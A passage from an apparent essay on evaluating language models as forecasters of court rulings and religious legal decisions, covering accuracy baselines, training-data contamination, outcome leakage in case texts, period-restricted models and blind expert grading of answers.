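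In 2017 Daniel Katz and colleagues reported 70 per cent accuracy over nearly two centuries of cases. These figures look less impressive beside the simple baseline of always predicting a reversal. The Court tends to choose cases in which it suspects the lower court was wrong, and in the term that began in October 2024 this baseline would have been right in 73 per cent of cases. When Stiglitz reran the older methods on that term, Ruger's was right in 72 per cent of cases and Katz's in 75 per cent. Katz's fell to 73 per cent when it could use only facts known by the time of oral argument.

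The FantasySCOTUS crowd correctly predicted 76 per cent of that term's cases. Josh Blackman, who founded the league, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that the best players reach 85 per cent. But in a league with many players, some will do that well partly by luck.

Stiglitz trained a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the briefs, lower-court decisions and oral arguments from the 2010 to 2023 terms, and tested it on the 2024 term. It predicted 46 of the 56 outcomes correctly (82 per cent), five more than always predicting a reversal would have. That advantage comes entirely from the nine cases where it predicted an affirmance, seven of them correctly. Two equally good forecasters who disagreed on nine cases would split them seven to two or more unevenly about 18 per cent of the time.

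The model missed eight of the 15 affirmances, including five of the six unanimous ones. An affirmance isn't necessarily a departure from precedent, but it is less common than a reversal, and the model mostly predicted reversal when the evidence was weak. Its Brier score for individual justices' votes was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is certain that every justice will vote to reverse. A fairer baseline would give every vote a 65 per cent chance of reversal, the actual share that term, and would score 0.23.

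Other researchers have asked general-purpose models for forecasts without training them on past terms. Stiglitz cites a study by Amit Haim and colleagues in which such models got 76 to 82 per cent of the 2023 term's cases right, slightly below the human crowd. Any model whose training data extended past the decisions may have recalled some outcomes instead of predicting them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to forecast a 2018 appeals decision and gave the decision's exact date.

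Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term opened, so none could have learned the rulings in training. They found that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices' votes came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment, which a forecaster can apply without analysing the case. The models also predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court then decided on narrow technical grounds.

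### Ordinary lawsuits and individual judges

Lera and colleagues trained a statistical model on the earliest 80 per cent of 102,721 civil cases filed in 12 American states and tested it on the rest. A language model extracted facts from each document, and the statistical model then forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only documents filed before the outcome. It was right for 61 per cent of the documents, against 45 per cent for always predicting a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss more than 90 per cent probability, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time, but it made such forecasts for only about one document in twenty.

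The five most useful inputs all measured how often plaintiffs had won similar earlier cases, so a precedent-matching baseline is hard to beat, at least in ordinary litigation. The text of the filings, the similar cases and the records of the judges and law firms together raised accuracy only from 58 to 61 per cent. They helped most in cases that were already fairly clear and did nothing for the hardest ones. Those cases may be hard because the law doesn't settle them or because the deciding facts never reached the public record, and Lera and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. Fatwa councils are likely to see a large share of hard questions, since a local mufti can answer the easy ones.

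Knowing who the judge was added little to these forecasts, but Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, found the opposite in French appeals over which parent a child should live with. He trained some models on a single judge's past rulings and one general model on the rulings of many judges. The best single-judge model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 92.85 per cent, compared with 82.63 per cent for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as many examples.

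A comparison with the best single-judge model exaggerates the gap, because the easiest judge to predict may be one who nearly always rules the same way, and 67 per cent of the rulings placed the child with the mother. But Zambrano reports that the single-judge models did better consistently, and that what they had learned didn't carry over to other judges. French law lists factors for judges to consider in these cases without saying how much each one weighs, so much depends on the individual judge. In the American study, the outcomes of similar earlier cases may already have reflected the judges' habits. A religious tradition that gives a mufti wide discretion would probably resemble the French appeals more than the American cases, so a forecaster who had read that mufti's past fatwas would have a large advantage.

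No one appears to have published a test that asks a model to forecast fatwas, responsa or Vatican rulings issued after its training data ends. The nearest religious test may be *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic finance. Its judge model compares a model's answer with an existing fatwa and awards up to ten points: four for giving the same ruling with its main justification, two for keeping its conditions and exceptions, two for avoiding errors of doctrine, and two for clarity and directness. A tester could apply the same scheme to fatwas issued after the cutoff, but a model that argued well for the opposite ruling would lose most of the points.

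### Knowing the law and knowing the judges

A forecaster can predict rulings well by knowing who will decide and what pressures they face. Ruger's model predicted rulings more accurately than the experts did, without using any legal argument as input. Stiglitz says that his model learns, for instance, that Justice Thomas tends to vote to reverse when Justice Sotomayor has been critical of the respondent at oral argument. A clerk could use that pattern to predict votes but would learn nothing from it about how to write a brief.

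Conversely, a competent member of a tradition may disagree with a ruling on good grounds. Between the Vatican's answer of 2021 and *Fiducia supplicans*, Pope Francis appointed a new head of the doctrinal office, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández. Someone who followed Vatican appointments had a better chance of foreseeing the change than someone who had only studied moral theology. A theologian who reasoned carefully from the 2021 text and predicted that the office would allow no blessings would have scored zero. Yet many Catholic bishops in Africa, who know the tradition as well as anyone, declined to allow the new blessings in their dioceses.

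How much the ability to forecast rulings matters depends partly on what law is. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law in 1897 as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". If he was right, a good forecaster of rulings knows the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this describes the law as an outsider sees it. People who accept a body of rules use them as reasons for acting and for criticising others, and a judge deciding a case gets no help from a prediction of her own decision. Hart's objection is even stronger for a tradition in MacIntyre's sense, since its members take part in an argument. On this view, a forecasting score alone measures what a well-informed outsider knows.

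Forecasts based on who is deciding a case sometimes fail. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Court reviewed a man's conviction for making false statements to a federal agency. Stiglitz's model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they are usually unsympathetic to criminal defendants. Both voted to reverse, because the law punishes false statements but not ones that are only misleading. Stiglitz thinks their commitment to a statute's exact words may have outweighed their usual leaning. A forecaster who had weighed the argument about the word "false" would have had a better chance of predicting those two votes, so a tester could look separately at the rulings in which members voted against their usual side.

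### Scoring the reasons as well

The usual reply to the objection is to score the model's reasons along with its forecast. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) did this for 22 freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 was given the facts of each case and asked whether the Court would find a violation. Three senior law students then rated how thoroughly the model's answer covered each of the four steps the Court follows: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was proportionate.

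With little guidance, GPT-5.4 was right in 82 per cent of cases and its reasoning scored 3.95 out of 5. With an expert's description of the four steps, its reasoning score rose to 4.45 and its accuracy fell to 77 per cent, the same as always predicting a violation. The drop in accuracy is a single case, too small to be meaningful, but the reasoning clearly improved without making the forecasts any better, so neither score can substitute for the other.

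The experiment was easier than a real forecast. The Court had published some of the judgments before GPT-5.4's training cutoff. The facts came from the judgments, and the prompt listed the precedents the Court had cited. The grading is a bigger problem for answering the objection, because the students compared the model's reasoning with the Court's. A sound dissent would lose marks for leaving out steps the majority thought important.

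Testers can avoid this by having the graders judge the reasons before they learn the ruling. Where a body publishes dissents, as the European Court does, the graders can then check the model's reasons against the dissents too. Raina and colleagues also used a measure that takes less work, comparing the paragraphs of the facts that the model cited with those the Court cited. The overlap was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 whatever the prompt. This measure shows roughly whether a model relies on the facts that the judges found important, and it doesn't require anyone to agree about the outcome.

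A model's forecast and its reasons can score very differently, as a 1999 fatwa shows. The European Council for Fatwa and Research allowed Muslims in Western Europe to buy a home with an interest-bearing mortgage if they had no alternative. The general ban on usury pointed to the opposite answer, so this was a departure case. The majority argued that a widespread need can count as a necessity, which lifts some prohibitions. They also cited a Hanafi opinion that relaxes certain contract rules for Muslims living in non-Muslim lands. A model that forecast permission because it assumed the council wanted to be helpful would get the ruling right without giving an argument any jurist could use. Another model might forecast prohibition, arguing that a family can meet its need for shelter by renting. That forecast would be wrong, but a dissenting council member could have made the same argument.

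A tester can also ask two questions about each case: what the council will rule, and what it ought to rule by its own standards. The answers may differ, as when a lawyer tells a client that the law is on his side but he will probably lose. To check whether the model distinguishes the two questions, the tester can ask both again with a different list of council members. The new members should belong to the same school as the old ones, because a council of Malikis would have no reason to accept the Hanafi opinion about contracts. The forecast may reasonably change, but the answer about what the council ought to rule should stay the same.

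## How can later rulings be kept out of what the model has seen?

A correct forecast is no evidence of skill if the model has already read the ruling. The answer can reach a model in three ways. The ruling, or later discussion of it, may be in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Someone who knew the ruling may have written the question in a way that hints at the answer. A model that can search the web may also find a document written after the ruling. The last two are forms of leakage.

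Testing a model only on rulings issued after its training cutoff prevents contamination but not leakage. It also leaves few rulings to test the model on, because councils rule slowly. So testers are tempted to use older rulings and try to stop the model from using what it knows about them.

### When the person who answered also wrote the question

Printed collections of responsa and fatwas often give only a summary of the question, written by the person who answered it. Suppose a baker writes his rabbi three pages about a mouse he found in a vat of oil, his quarrel with the supplier and his daughter's wedding. The rabbi prints two lines saying that a mouse fell into a vat of oil and that throwing the oil away would cause the owner a heavy loss. A reader can tell from this that the loss matters, and may guess that the rabbi was lenient. The rabbi has already done the hardest part of the work,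 picking the relevant facts out of the letter.

Some rulings answer questions that nobody sent. According to a long-standing rabbinic tradition, Israel Isserlein, a fifteenth-century Austrian rabbi, made up the questions in his *Terumat ha-Deshen* himself. Fatwa websites can have a milder version of this problem if their editors shorten questions or file them under headings such as "forbidden sales".

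If the original letters or emails survive, a tester can ask the mufti or council for them and have someone who doesn't know the rulings remove the names. If they don't survive, the tester can at least measure the hints in the printed questions by asking people who have never studied the tradition to guess the rulings from them. If these people do much better than someone who always guesses the most common ruling, either the wording reveals the answers or common sense is enough to reach them. In both cases the questions are a poor test of whether a model grasps the tradition's standards.

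### What the wording of court judgments gives away

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in court decisions. In 2023 Masha Medvedeva and colleagues distinguished three tasks that papers tend to call prediction. Outcome identification means finding the ruling in a text that states it. Classification means sorting judgments by outcome after someone has removed the ruling, although the judge wrote the remaining text knowing how the case ended. Only forecasting is limited to documents written before the judgment. By these definitions, a test built from printed responsa is usually classification.

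Two years earlier, Medvedeva and colleagues tried to forecast rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Accuracy fell when their models learned from documents written before judgment instead of summaries taken from the judgments. The drop may have come partly from losing hints about the outcome and partly from losing facts that the parties legitimately presented later.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured the hints more directly in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*. They used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal. For each claim, a program predicted whether the worker won, lost or got some other result, such as an order to submit more evidence. The program received a few words describing the claim and a short summary of the facts. A language model wrote the summaries from the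 judgments and was instructed to leave out the outcome.

Watson and colleagues scored the programs by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for wins, losses and other results. For wins, F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of predicted wins that were real wins and recall is the share of real wins that the program predicted. Workers lost 48.8 per cent of the claims, but a program that always predicted a loss would score only about 22 out of 100 on macro-F1, because its F1 would be zero for both wins and other results.

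The researchers' best program learned from the 5,000 most common three-word phrases in the summaries. A language model then picked out 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "respondents failed to", and the researchers tested the program both with only those phrases and without them.

| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Program using all 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Program using only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.07 |
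| Program trained on all phrases, with the 200 hidden during the test | 60.85 |
| Program retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |
| Law doctoral students reading the same summaries | about 51 |

A program given only 200 phrases beat doctoral students who specialised in employment law, so outscoring trained people on texts like these is poor evidence of legal judgment. But retraining the program without these giveaway phrases lowered its score by less than one point, and Watson and colleagues conclude that the remaining text still contains useful information.

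Both results are less clear than they look. The list of giveaways includes "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages. A lawyer would know the type of claim before the hearing, and workers may win such claims more often, so part of the 56.07 probably comes from information a forecaster could fairly use. When a law professor sorted a sample of 30 phrases into giveaways and others, the language model's choices matched the professor's only 53 per cent of the time.

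The 61.62 may be too high, because the other 4,800 phrases also come from summaries of finished judgments, written after the tribunal had decided whose account to believe. A summary that reports the employer's version of events as fact reveals a good deal about the outcome without using any of the 200 phrases. To measure this effect, researchers would need the forms that workers and employers file before the hearing, which they can rarely get.

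Simple keyword searches can find cruder leaks. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) is a benchmark built from the public court registries of five European countries. Ovcharov checked how much of it a program could solve by looking for the name of each possible answer near the top of the document. The program correctly identified which of two forms a Dutch decision took 96 per cent of the time, because the documents usually print the form. When Ovcharov hid the names of the possible answers, one language model's accuracy fell from 100 to 52 per cent, about what guessing would give. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy hardly changed, presumably because it recognised the form from the rest of the text. All the Lithuanian documents came with a header from the court website that gave the category of the case, and a fatwa site's headings might do the same.

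In one task, Ovcharov removed the ruling from French cases and asked models to predict the outcome. Seven of his models got between 30 and 41 per cent right, while always choosing the most common of the seven outcomes would get 32 per cent. France's highest civil and criminal court, which rules on points of law, issued most of these decisions, so the facts alone may reveal little about the outcome. The result is still a warning that accuracy can fall sharply when a tester removes the answer from the text.

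### Documents from after the ruling

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, researchers at Northwestern University looked for leaks in the explanations that models give for their forecasts. They split each explanation into claims and found the earliest date on which anyone could have known each one. Then they showed the model different subsets of the claims and recorded how its forecast changed. From this they calculated each claim's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the forecast over all the orders in which the claims could be added. If a forecast depends on three claims with effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first comes from after the forecast date, the leaked share is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent.

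The researchers told three models to use only information from before a given date. On 1,942 questions whose answers the models could have met in training, the leaked share averaged 1.0 to 5.2 per cent. When the models also received web search results filtered by date, it rose to between 4.7 and 13.1 per cent. On 827 questions settled after every model's cutoff, so that the models could not remember the answers, the leaked share with search was 17 to 19 per cent. Date filters fail because many pages carry the wrong date and website owners edit pages after publishing them.

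For 100 US Supreme Court cases, leaks made little difference on average. Web search raised the leaked share from 11.7 to 32.5 per cent, but it improved the model's score only from 0.815 to 0.835 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model was fairly small, and a larger one might remember more rulings.

A single case can still be badly contaminated. Joyce Hargress appealed to a federal court after the US government refused her disability benefits, and she lost. The researchers asked the model for a forecast as of 29 December 2017, before the court had ruled. The model gave her no chance of winning, and all five of its reasons described the court's later decision. After a checking step removed those reasons, the model started again from older facts, such as the court's habit of deferring to the agency, and gave her a 15 per cent chance.

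The model had dated the decision 11 January 2018, but the court ruled on 27 February. So the model had either misremembered the case or invented a ruling that happened to be right, and the method treats both as leaks. The method also misses any leak that doesn't appear in the model's answer. A model could recall a ruling but justify its prediction only with legitimate reasons that predate the ruling, so even the 15 per cent may be partly due to memory.

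A tester who wants the model to consult documents can avoid the problem of wrong dates by saving the documents before the ruling comes out and giving the model only those. They should include the debate leading up to the ruling, which is legitimate evidence however strongly it points to the answer. In October 2023, two months before *Fiducia supplicans*, the Vatican published a reply from Pope Francis to five cardinals that left room for some blessings of same-sex couples. People who follow the Vatican used that reply, and a model should be able to use it too.

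Even a legitimate forecast can be weak evidence of skill. In May 2022, Politico published a draft of the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, about seven weeks before the Court issued it. Anyone who had read the draft could predict the ruling without understanding the law. Testers should therefore record whether the winning argument in each ruling was already in print, and give more weight to the cases where it wasn't.

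### Testing on rulings the model may have read

The easiest remedy for contamination is to tell the model to ignore what it knows from after a certain date. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this on three models in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* The hardest questions were those where a later event affected the answer but was not mentioned. On these, a plain instruction worked between 39 and 62 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The best prompts, which had the model restate the limit and recall relevant facts with their years before answering, raised this to between 59 and 71 per cent.

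Asking the models to think step by step made the instruction to set aside later knowledge less effective. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 51 to 25 per cent, and Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the model recall later facts. Newer models may follow the instruction better. But testers must let a model reason to see how it argues, and reasoning seems to make the instruction harder to follow.

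Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, found the same weakness in an older model, Llama 2. They gave it earnings calls from autumn 2019, in which company executives discuss results with investors, and asked what risks the companies would face in 2020. It mentioned COVID-19 in 12.2 per cent of its answers, and still did in 6.8 per cent when told to consider only information up to the date of the call.

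Sarkar and Vafa also tested for contamination by asking about events that no one could have reliably predicted. Llama 2 picked the winner in 70 to 80 per cent of very close elections to the US House of Representatives. A tester can likewise ask the model for details that no standard of argument could determine, such as a ruling's date or how many council members voted against it. If the model gets these right more often than chance would predict, it has seen the ruling. Wrong answers don't show that it hasn't, because it may have learned the ruling but not its date.

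Disguising the case takes more work and is not much safer. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified the company 70 per cent of the time, or 61 per cent when they removed product names as well. Famous responsa are probably just as easy to recognise from their facts.

Rewriting the facts can also change the right answer. If a tester disguised the 1999 fatwa on mortgages by moving the family from Western Europe to Cairo, the Hanafi opinion about non-Muslim lands would no longer apply. Scholars therefore have to check every rewritten case, as they do when a tester changes a decisive fact on purpose.

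Testers can also compare a model's scores on rulings from before and after its cutoff. Sarkar and Vafa recommend reporting both but call the comparison an indirect test, because the later rulings may simply be harder. The precedent-matching baseline can help, since it has no memory of the rulings it predicts. Suppose a model scores 85 per cent before its cutoff and 70 per cent after it. If the baseline falls from 80 to 65 per cent over the same rulings, greater difficulty could explain the whole drop. If the baseline falls only from 80 to 78, the other 13 points of the model's drop are probably due mostly to memory. The cutoff may also be fuzzy, because a model's knowledge can become sparse at a different date from the one its developer announces.

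### Private questions and commissioned cases

Keeping questions private stops developers from training models on them, deliberately or by accident. Elmahjub and colleagues withhold 80 per cent of IslamicLegalBench for this reason. This protects the wording of their questions and answers, but developers can still train on the books the answers come from. A model trained on the *Hidāya* can answer a private question about it from memory. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Other scholars can question the benchmark's list of Abū Ḥanīfa's conditions for an advance sale only because the researchers published that example.

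In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty with a benchmark that tests whether models can write as people did between 1831 and 1930. They share only a sample of their 866 questions online, but point out that the past is finite and it is too late to create a truly secret test set from it. They propose instead that developers exclude the books behind a benchmark from training.

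They also checked whether models had memorised their sources. They hid 60 names that no one could work out from the context, taken from 16 fairly obscure books, and asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts. A tester could do the same with a collection of responsa by hiding the name of the questioner's town. A model that can supply the name was trained on the text, though one that can't may still have memorised the ruling.

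The safest questions are ones whose answers no one has published. A tester can ask scholars to write new cases and rule on them before any model sees them. The tester should search the literature for earlier rulings on the same facts, since a scholar may recreate a well-known case without realizing it. Before testing, the tester can also publish a hash of the answer file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. This lets the tester prove later that no one changed the answers after seeing the models' responses.

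Commissioned cases cost more than printed ones, and each use makes it more likely that later models will have seen them. When a tester sends a case to a company's model, the company gets a copy and could train on it unless its contract forbids that. If the tester publishes examples with the results, the next generation of models may be trained on those too. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new cases and should retire old ones.

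### Models trained only on old texts

Another way to prevent contamination is to train a model only on texts published up to a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on English texts published between 1700 and 1913. Nick Levine and colleagues released a larger model, Talkie, in 2026, with training data that runs to the end of 1930. In principle, a researcher could ask either model about any ruling made after its cutoff.

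Some later text still gets in. Libraries stamp their books and scanning software adds labels, which Luo and colleagues tried to filter out. A harder problem is that catalogues often date a journal by its first issue, so a 1964 volume of a journal founded in 1890 is dated 1890. TypewriterLM could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced both answers to such misdated volumes. Talkie correctly named the US president of 1936.

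The same mistakes would matter a lot for religious texts. The Cairo journal *al-Manār*, founded in 1898, published the reformer Rashīd Riḍā's fatwas until his death in 1935. A program that dated the whole journal by its first issue would file his last fatwas under 1898. Modern editions of classical works often have footnotes saying which opinion later scholars adopted. If the catalogue dates an edition by its original author, a modern editor's note about a twentieth-century fatwa can enter the training data as part of a medieval legal manual.

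The choice of texts in a collection can also reveal later judgments, even if every text is old. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of financial news about companies that survived, which would make small companies look more successful than they were. Similarly, the old legal books in libraries today are often the ones that later jurists valued enough to copy and print. A model trained on them would see more of the arguments that eventually won than a jurist of the time did.

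The final stage of training can also bring in modern ideas if modern models supply the answers or ratings, as they did for Talkie. Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's training answers to words from passages written before 1913, plus common function words such as "the", but they still used modern models to help write the questions and choose the examples.

Luo and colleagues tested for leaks by asking about historical events. The better-informed version of TypewriterLM gave correct information about seven of 1,168 events after its cutoff, or 0.6 per cent. For events before its cutoff, which its training data could have covered, the figure was only 20 per cent, or 6 per cent if it also had to give the right year. The low figure for later events is therefore partly due to the model's poor recall, and its training data may contain leaked facts that don't show up in its answers.

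These models are also weak. Chronologic includes questions such as how far an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 thought the British official Thomas Macaulay was responsible for Western education in India. The historian had written that Indians founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. When Underwood and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the authentic answers compared with false or anachronistic ones, Talkie did best of the seven models they scored this way. But when models had to write their own answers, Talkie scored 33 out of 100 on the questions that required original passages, while GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on far more text, including a great deal written since 1930, scored 71.

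An old-text model could be tested on Anglican teaching on contraception. The Lambeth Conference, a meeting of Anglican bishops from around the world, condemned all artificial contraception in 1908 and repeated its warning in 1920. In 1930 the bishops allowed contraception where a couple had a clear moral duty to limit their family and a sound moral reason not to abstain from sex. This was a departure case, debated largely in English. Talkie is unsuitable for this test because its training data includes text from 1930, but TypewriterLM's training data ends before the ruling.

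A researcher could give TypewriterLM the 1908 resolution and the arguments that Anglicans published in the 1920s, then ask it to argue for and against an exception. If it produced the reasoning the bishops later gave, and the researcher had ruled out misdated texts, memory of the ruling could not explain the result. Graders would have to separate Anglican arguments from the economic arguments for smaller families that had circulated in English since the nineteenth century, because a model could repeat the economic ones without knowing what counts as a reason for a bishop.

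A failure would show very little, because TypewriterLM struggles even with primary-school science questions. A success would show that a model trained to predict text can learn to argue by a tradition's standards, but not that GPT-6 Astra or Claude had done so. A model trained on English books, mostly from Harvard's library, would also be of little use for testing later Hanafi rulings. Its training data may include Charles Hamilton's 1791 translation of the *Hidāya*, but almost none of the Arabic, Persian and Ottoman Turkish works in which Hanafis argued about it.

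## How do experts judge a model's answers to new cases?

When a scholar writes a new case for a test, a model has no published answer to recall. The case may also lack a single right answer, so someone has to judge the quality of the model's answer. The obvious judges are people who already do this kind of work, such as muftis who train younger muftis or rabbis who examine candidates for ordination. Most published experiments, however, have lacked either expert judges or new cases.

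### How new does a case have to be?

In March 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a kidney from a genetically modified pig into a living patient for the first time. Islamic law treats pigs as impure, but the legal question was mostly not new, because muftis had already ruled on heart valves and insulin taken from pigs, and most of their arguments carry over. One is that necessity permits what the law otherwise forbids. Another is *istiḥāla*, the doctrine that a substance loses its old legal status if it changes completely into something else, which Hanafis apply more broadly than Shāfiʿīs. A model trained on those fatwas can answer by replacing "valve" with "kidney", so the transplant is not a good test of how it handles new cases.

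The tester can make the case harder by changing the patient's circumstances, so that he is doing well on dialysis and will probably get a human kidney in three years. The jurist then has to decide whether escaping dialysis counts as a necessity.

A harder case comes from Guangzhou, where scientists reported in 2023 that they had grown early-stage kidneys made largely of human cells inside pig embryos. If surgeons could one day grow a kidney from a patient's own cells this way, would it count as part of a pig? The rulings on heart valves don't settle this, because a pig valve is pig tissue. A jurist would have to work out whether those rulings depended on what the tissue was made of or on the animal it came from.

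The same case can be hard in one tradition and easy in another. Jewish law forbids eating pigs but generally allows other uses of them, so a pig kidney transplant raises few problems for a rabbi.

For each case, the author should list the closest recorded rulings and explain why they don't settle it. A second scholar can then write the answer a student would give by copying the nearest ruling and its reasons. If that answer would earn full marks, the case isn't new enough.

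### From the case to a score

Suppose a tester has 40 new cases. Three qualified scholars and three models answer each one in at most 600 words, using the same library. The tester needs the scholars' scores to judge whether a model's average of 3 out of 4 is good.

An editor then removes names, greetings and formatting, and puts all the answers into a similar style. The editor might repair a weak argument by accident, so each scholar should check the edited version of their own answer, and someone else should compare the models' answers before and after editing. The judges should be people who neither wrote nor answered the cases. This can be difficult in a small tradition, where a judge may recognise a colleague's way of arguing.

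The judges read the answers in random order and score four parts separately. For the patient on dialysis, the scoring might look like this:

| Part | What the judge asks | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Is there a clear ruling that a competent scholar could defend? | The answer only advises the patient to ask a scholar |
| Sources | Do the cited passages exist, and do they support the claim? | The book is real but the passage isn't in it |
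| Inference | Does the ruling follow from the sources? | The answer appeals to necessity and never considers dialysis |
| Objections | Does the answer deal with the best opposing arguments? | The answer relies on *istiḥāla* and ignores the Shāfiʿī limits on it |

Experts can mark a model's sources, inference and ruling separately, because an answer with an invented source could still get a good overall mark if its ruling is sensible. Separate marks also show which skill a model lacks, although a model that picks the wrong source will probably get a low mark for its inference too. For some cases, the tester can therefore supply the correct sources and ask only for the inference.

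After scoring the answers, the judges guess which ones came from models. If they guess much better than chance, their opinions of AI may have affected the scores. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) describes an experiment in which labels alone seem to have affected people's choices. Participants saw pairs of answers to ethical dilemmas, one by GPT-4 and one by a human expert, and chose the more useful answer. Those who knew the sources chose the human's answer 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 46.3 per cent for those who didn't. A third group, who saw only the dilemmas, said 72.6 per cent of the time that they would rather have a human's advice.

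Judges can still guess whether a human or a model wrote an answer when its source is hidden. *A moral Turing test* (2026) asked people to make this guess about justifications for moral and non-moral choices. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. They also agreed more with the justifications they believed came from humans, whoever had written them.

### Could experts recognise the real philosopher?

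In the best-known test with expert judges, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, and collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking out the best. They matched the answers for length and checked the model's text for copied passages, though some cues remained. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

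The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 20 per cent, and the researchers had expected 80 per cent. If the experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, they recognised it about 39 per cent of the time, because 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants were close to chance.

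GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, so a similar test today would probably be harder for the experts. But the test measures how closely an answer resembles Dennett's. An expert who thinks "Dennett would never say that" may be reacting to a bad argument, an unusual word or a good argument that Dennett rejected. The questions also covered subjects Dennett had written about for decades, such as free will, so the model could do well by restating his positions.

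The same problem would arise in a test on a single rabbi's responsa. Two competent rabbis can answer the same question differently and both argue well. Judges looking for answers that sound like Rabbi Moses Isserles would mark down one that sounded like his contemporary Joseph Karo, whose law code Isserles annotated and often disagreed with, even if it was well argued. It makes more sense to test a grasp of the tradition's standards by asking judges how well each answer is argued.

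### Moral advice from a model and from a columnist

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate the quality of moral evaluations without knowing their source. The participants rated GPT-4's answers above the human ones, but undergraduates wrote the human answers, and there were only ten pairs.

In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a column in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

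The researchers recruited the 900 raters online from the American public. Their ratings show that people like GPT-4o's advice, which matters if people are going to follow it, but not that philosophers would think it better argued. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah did, which The Decoder reports could explain part of the difference in ratings but not all of it. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns, along with Appiah's answers, may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

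Their own study dealt with several of these problems. They used 20 dilemmas published in the column between May and August 2023. The version of GPT-4 they tested had training data up to September 2021, and OpenAI had not changed it since March 2023, according to an earlier working paper, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023). They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. They recruited 69 business students, 100 members of the public and 18 people with expertise in ethics (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi).

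Of the 17 experts who responded, six rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and 11 chose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. Across all participants, GPT-4's average rating was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference well within chance. The public chose GPT-4's advice 59.6 per cent of the time and the experts 55.5 per cent. But the experts' figure is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the odds runs from 0.51 to 3.00, equivalent to choosing GPT-4's advice 34 to 75 per cent of the time, so the experts might have clearly preferred either one.

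The dilemmas were new to the model, but advice-column letters are mostly about familiar matters, such as what people owe to relatives or colleagues. Decades of such columns give a model many similar cases to train on. The rabbi and the pastors judged how useful the advice was to a newspaper reader, and they might have given different marks if asked whether an answer was good Jewish law or sound Lutheran ethics. No one appears to have published a blind comparison in which qualified members of a religious tradition judge answers to unpublished cases by that tradition's standards.

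### Finding the facts that matter

A person who writes to a mufti usually doesn't know which facts are relevant. The letter about the mouse in the oil vat might describe the daughter's wedding at length but barely mention the size of the owner's loss. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025; published in conference proceedings in July 2026) tested whether models could pick out the relevant facts. It scored them on five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, combining the reasons into a judgment, and noticing what further information would help.

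In the first experiment, six models answered 12 short cases that earlier researchers had published. In the second, they answered 12 new cases based on an unpublished collection of stories, which mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. In both experiments, members of the public (590 in the first and 586 in the second) compared pairs of answers and said which did better on each ability.

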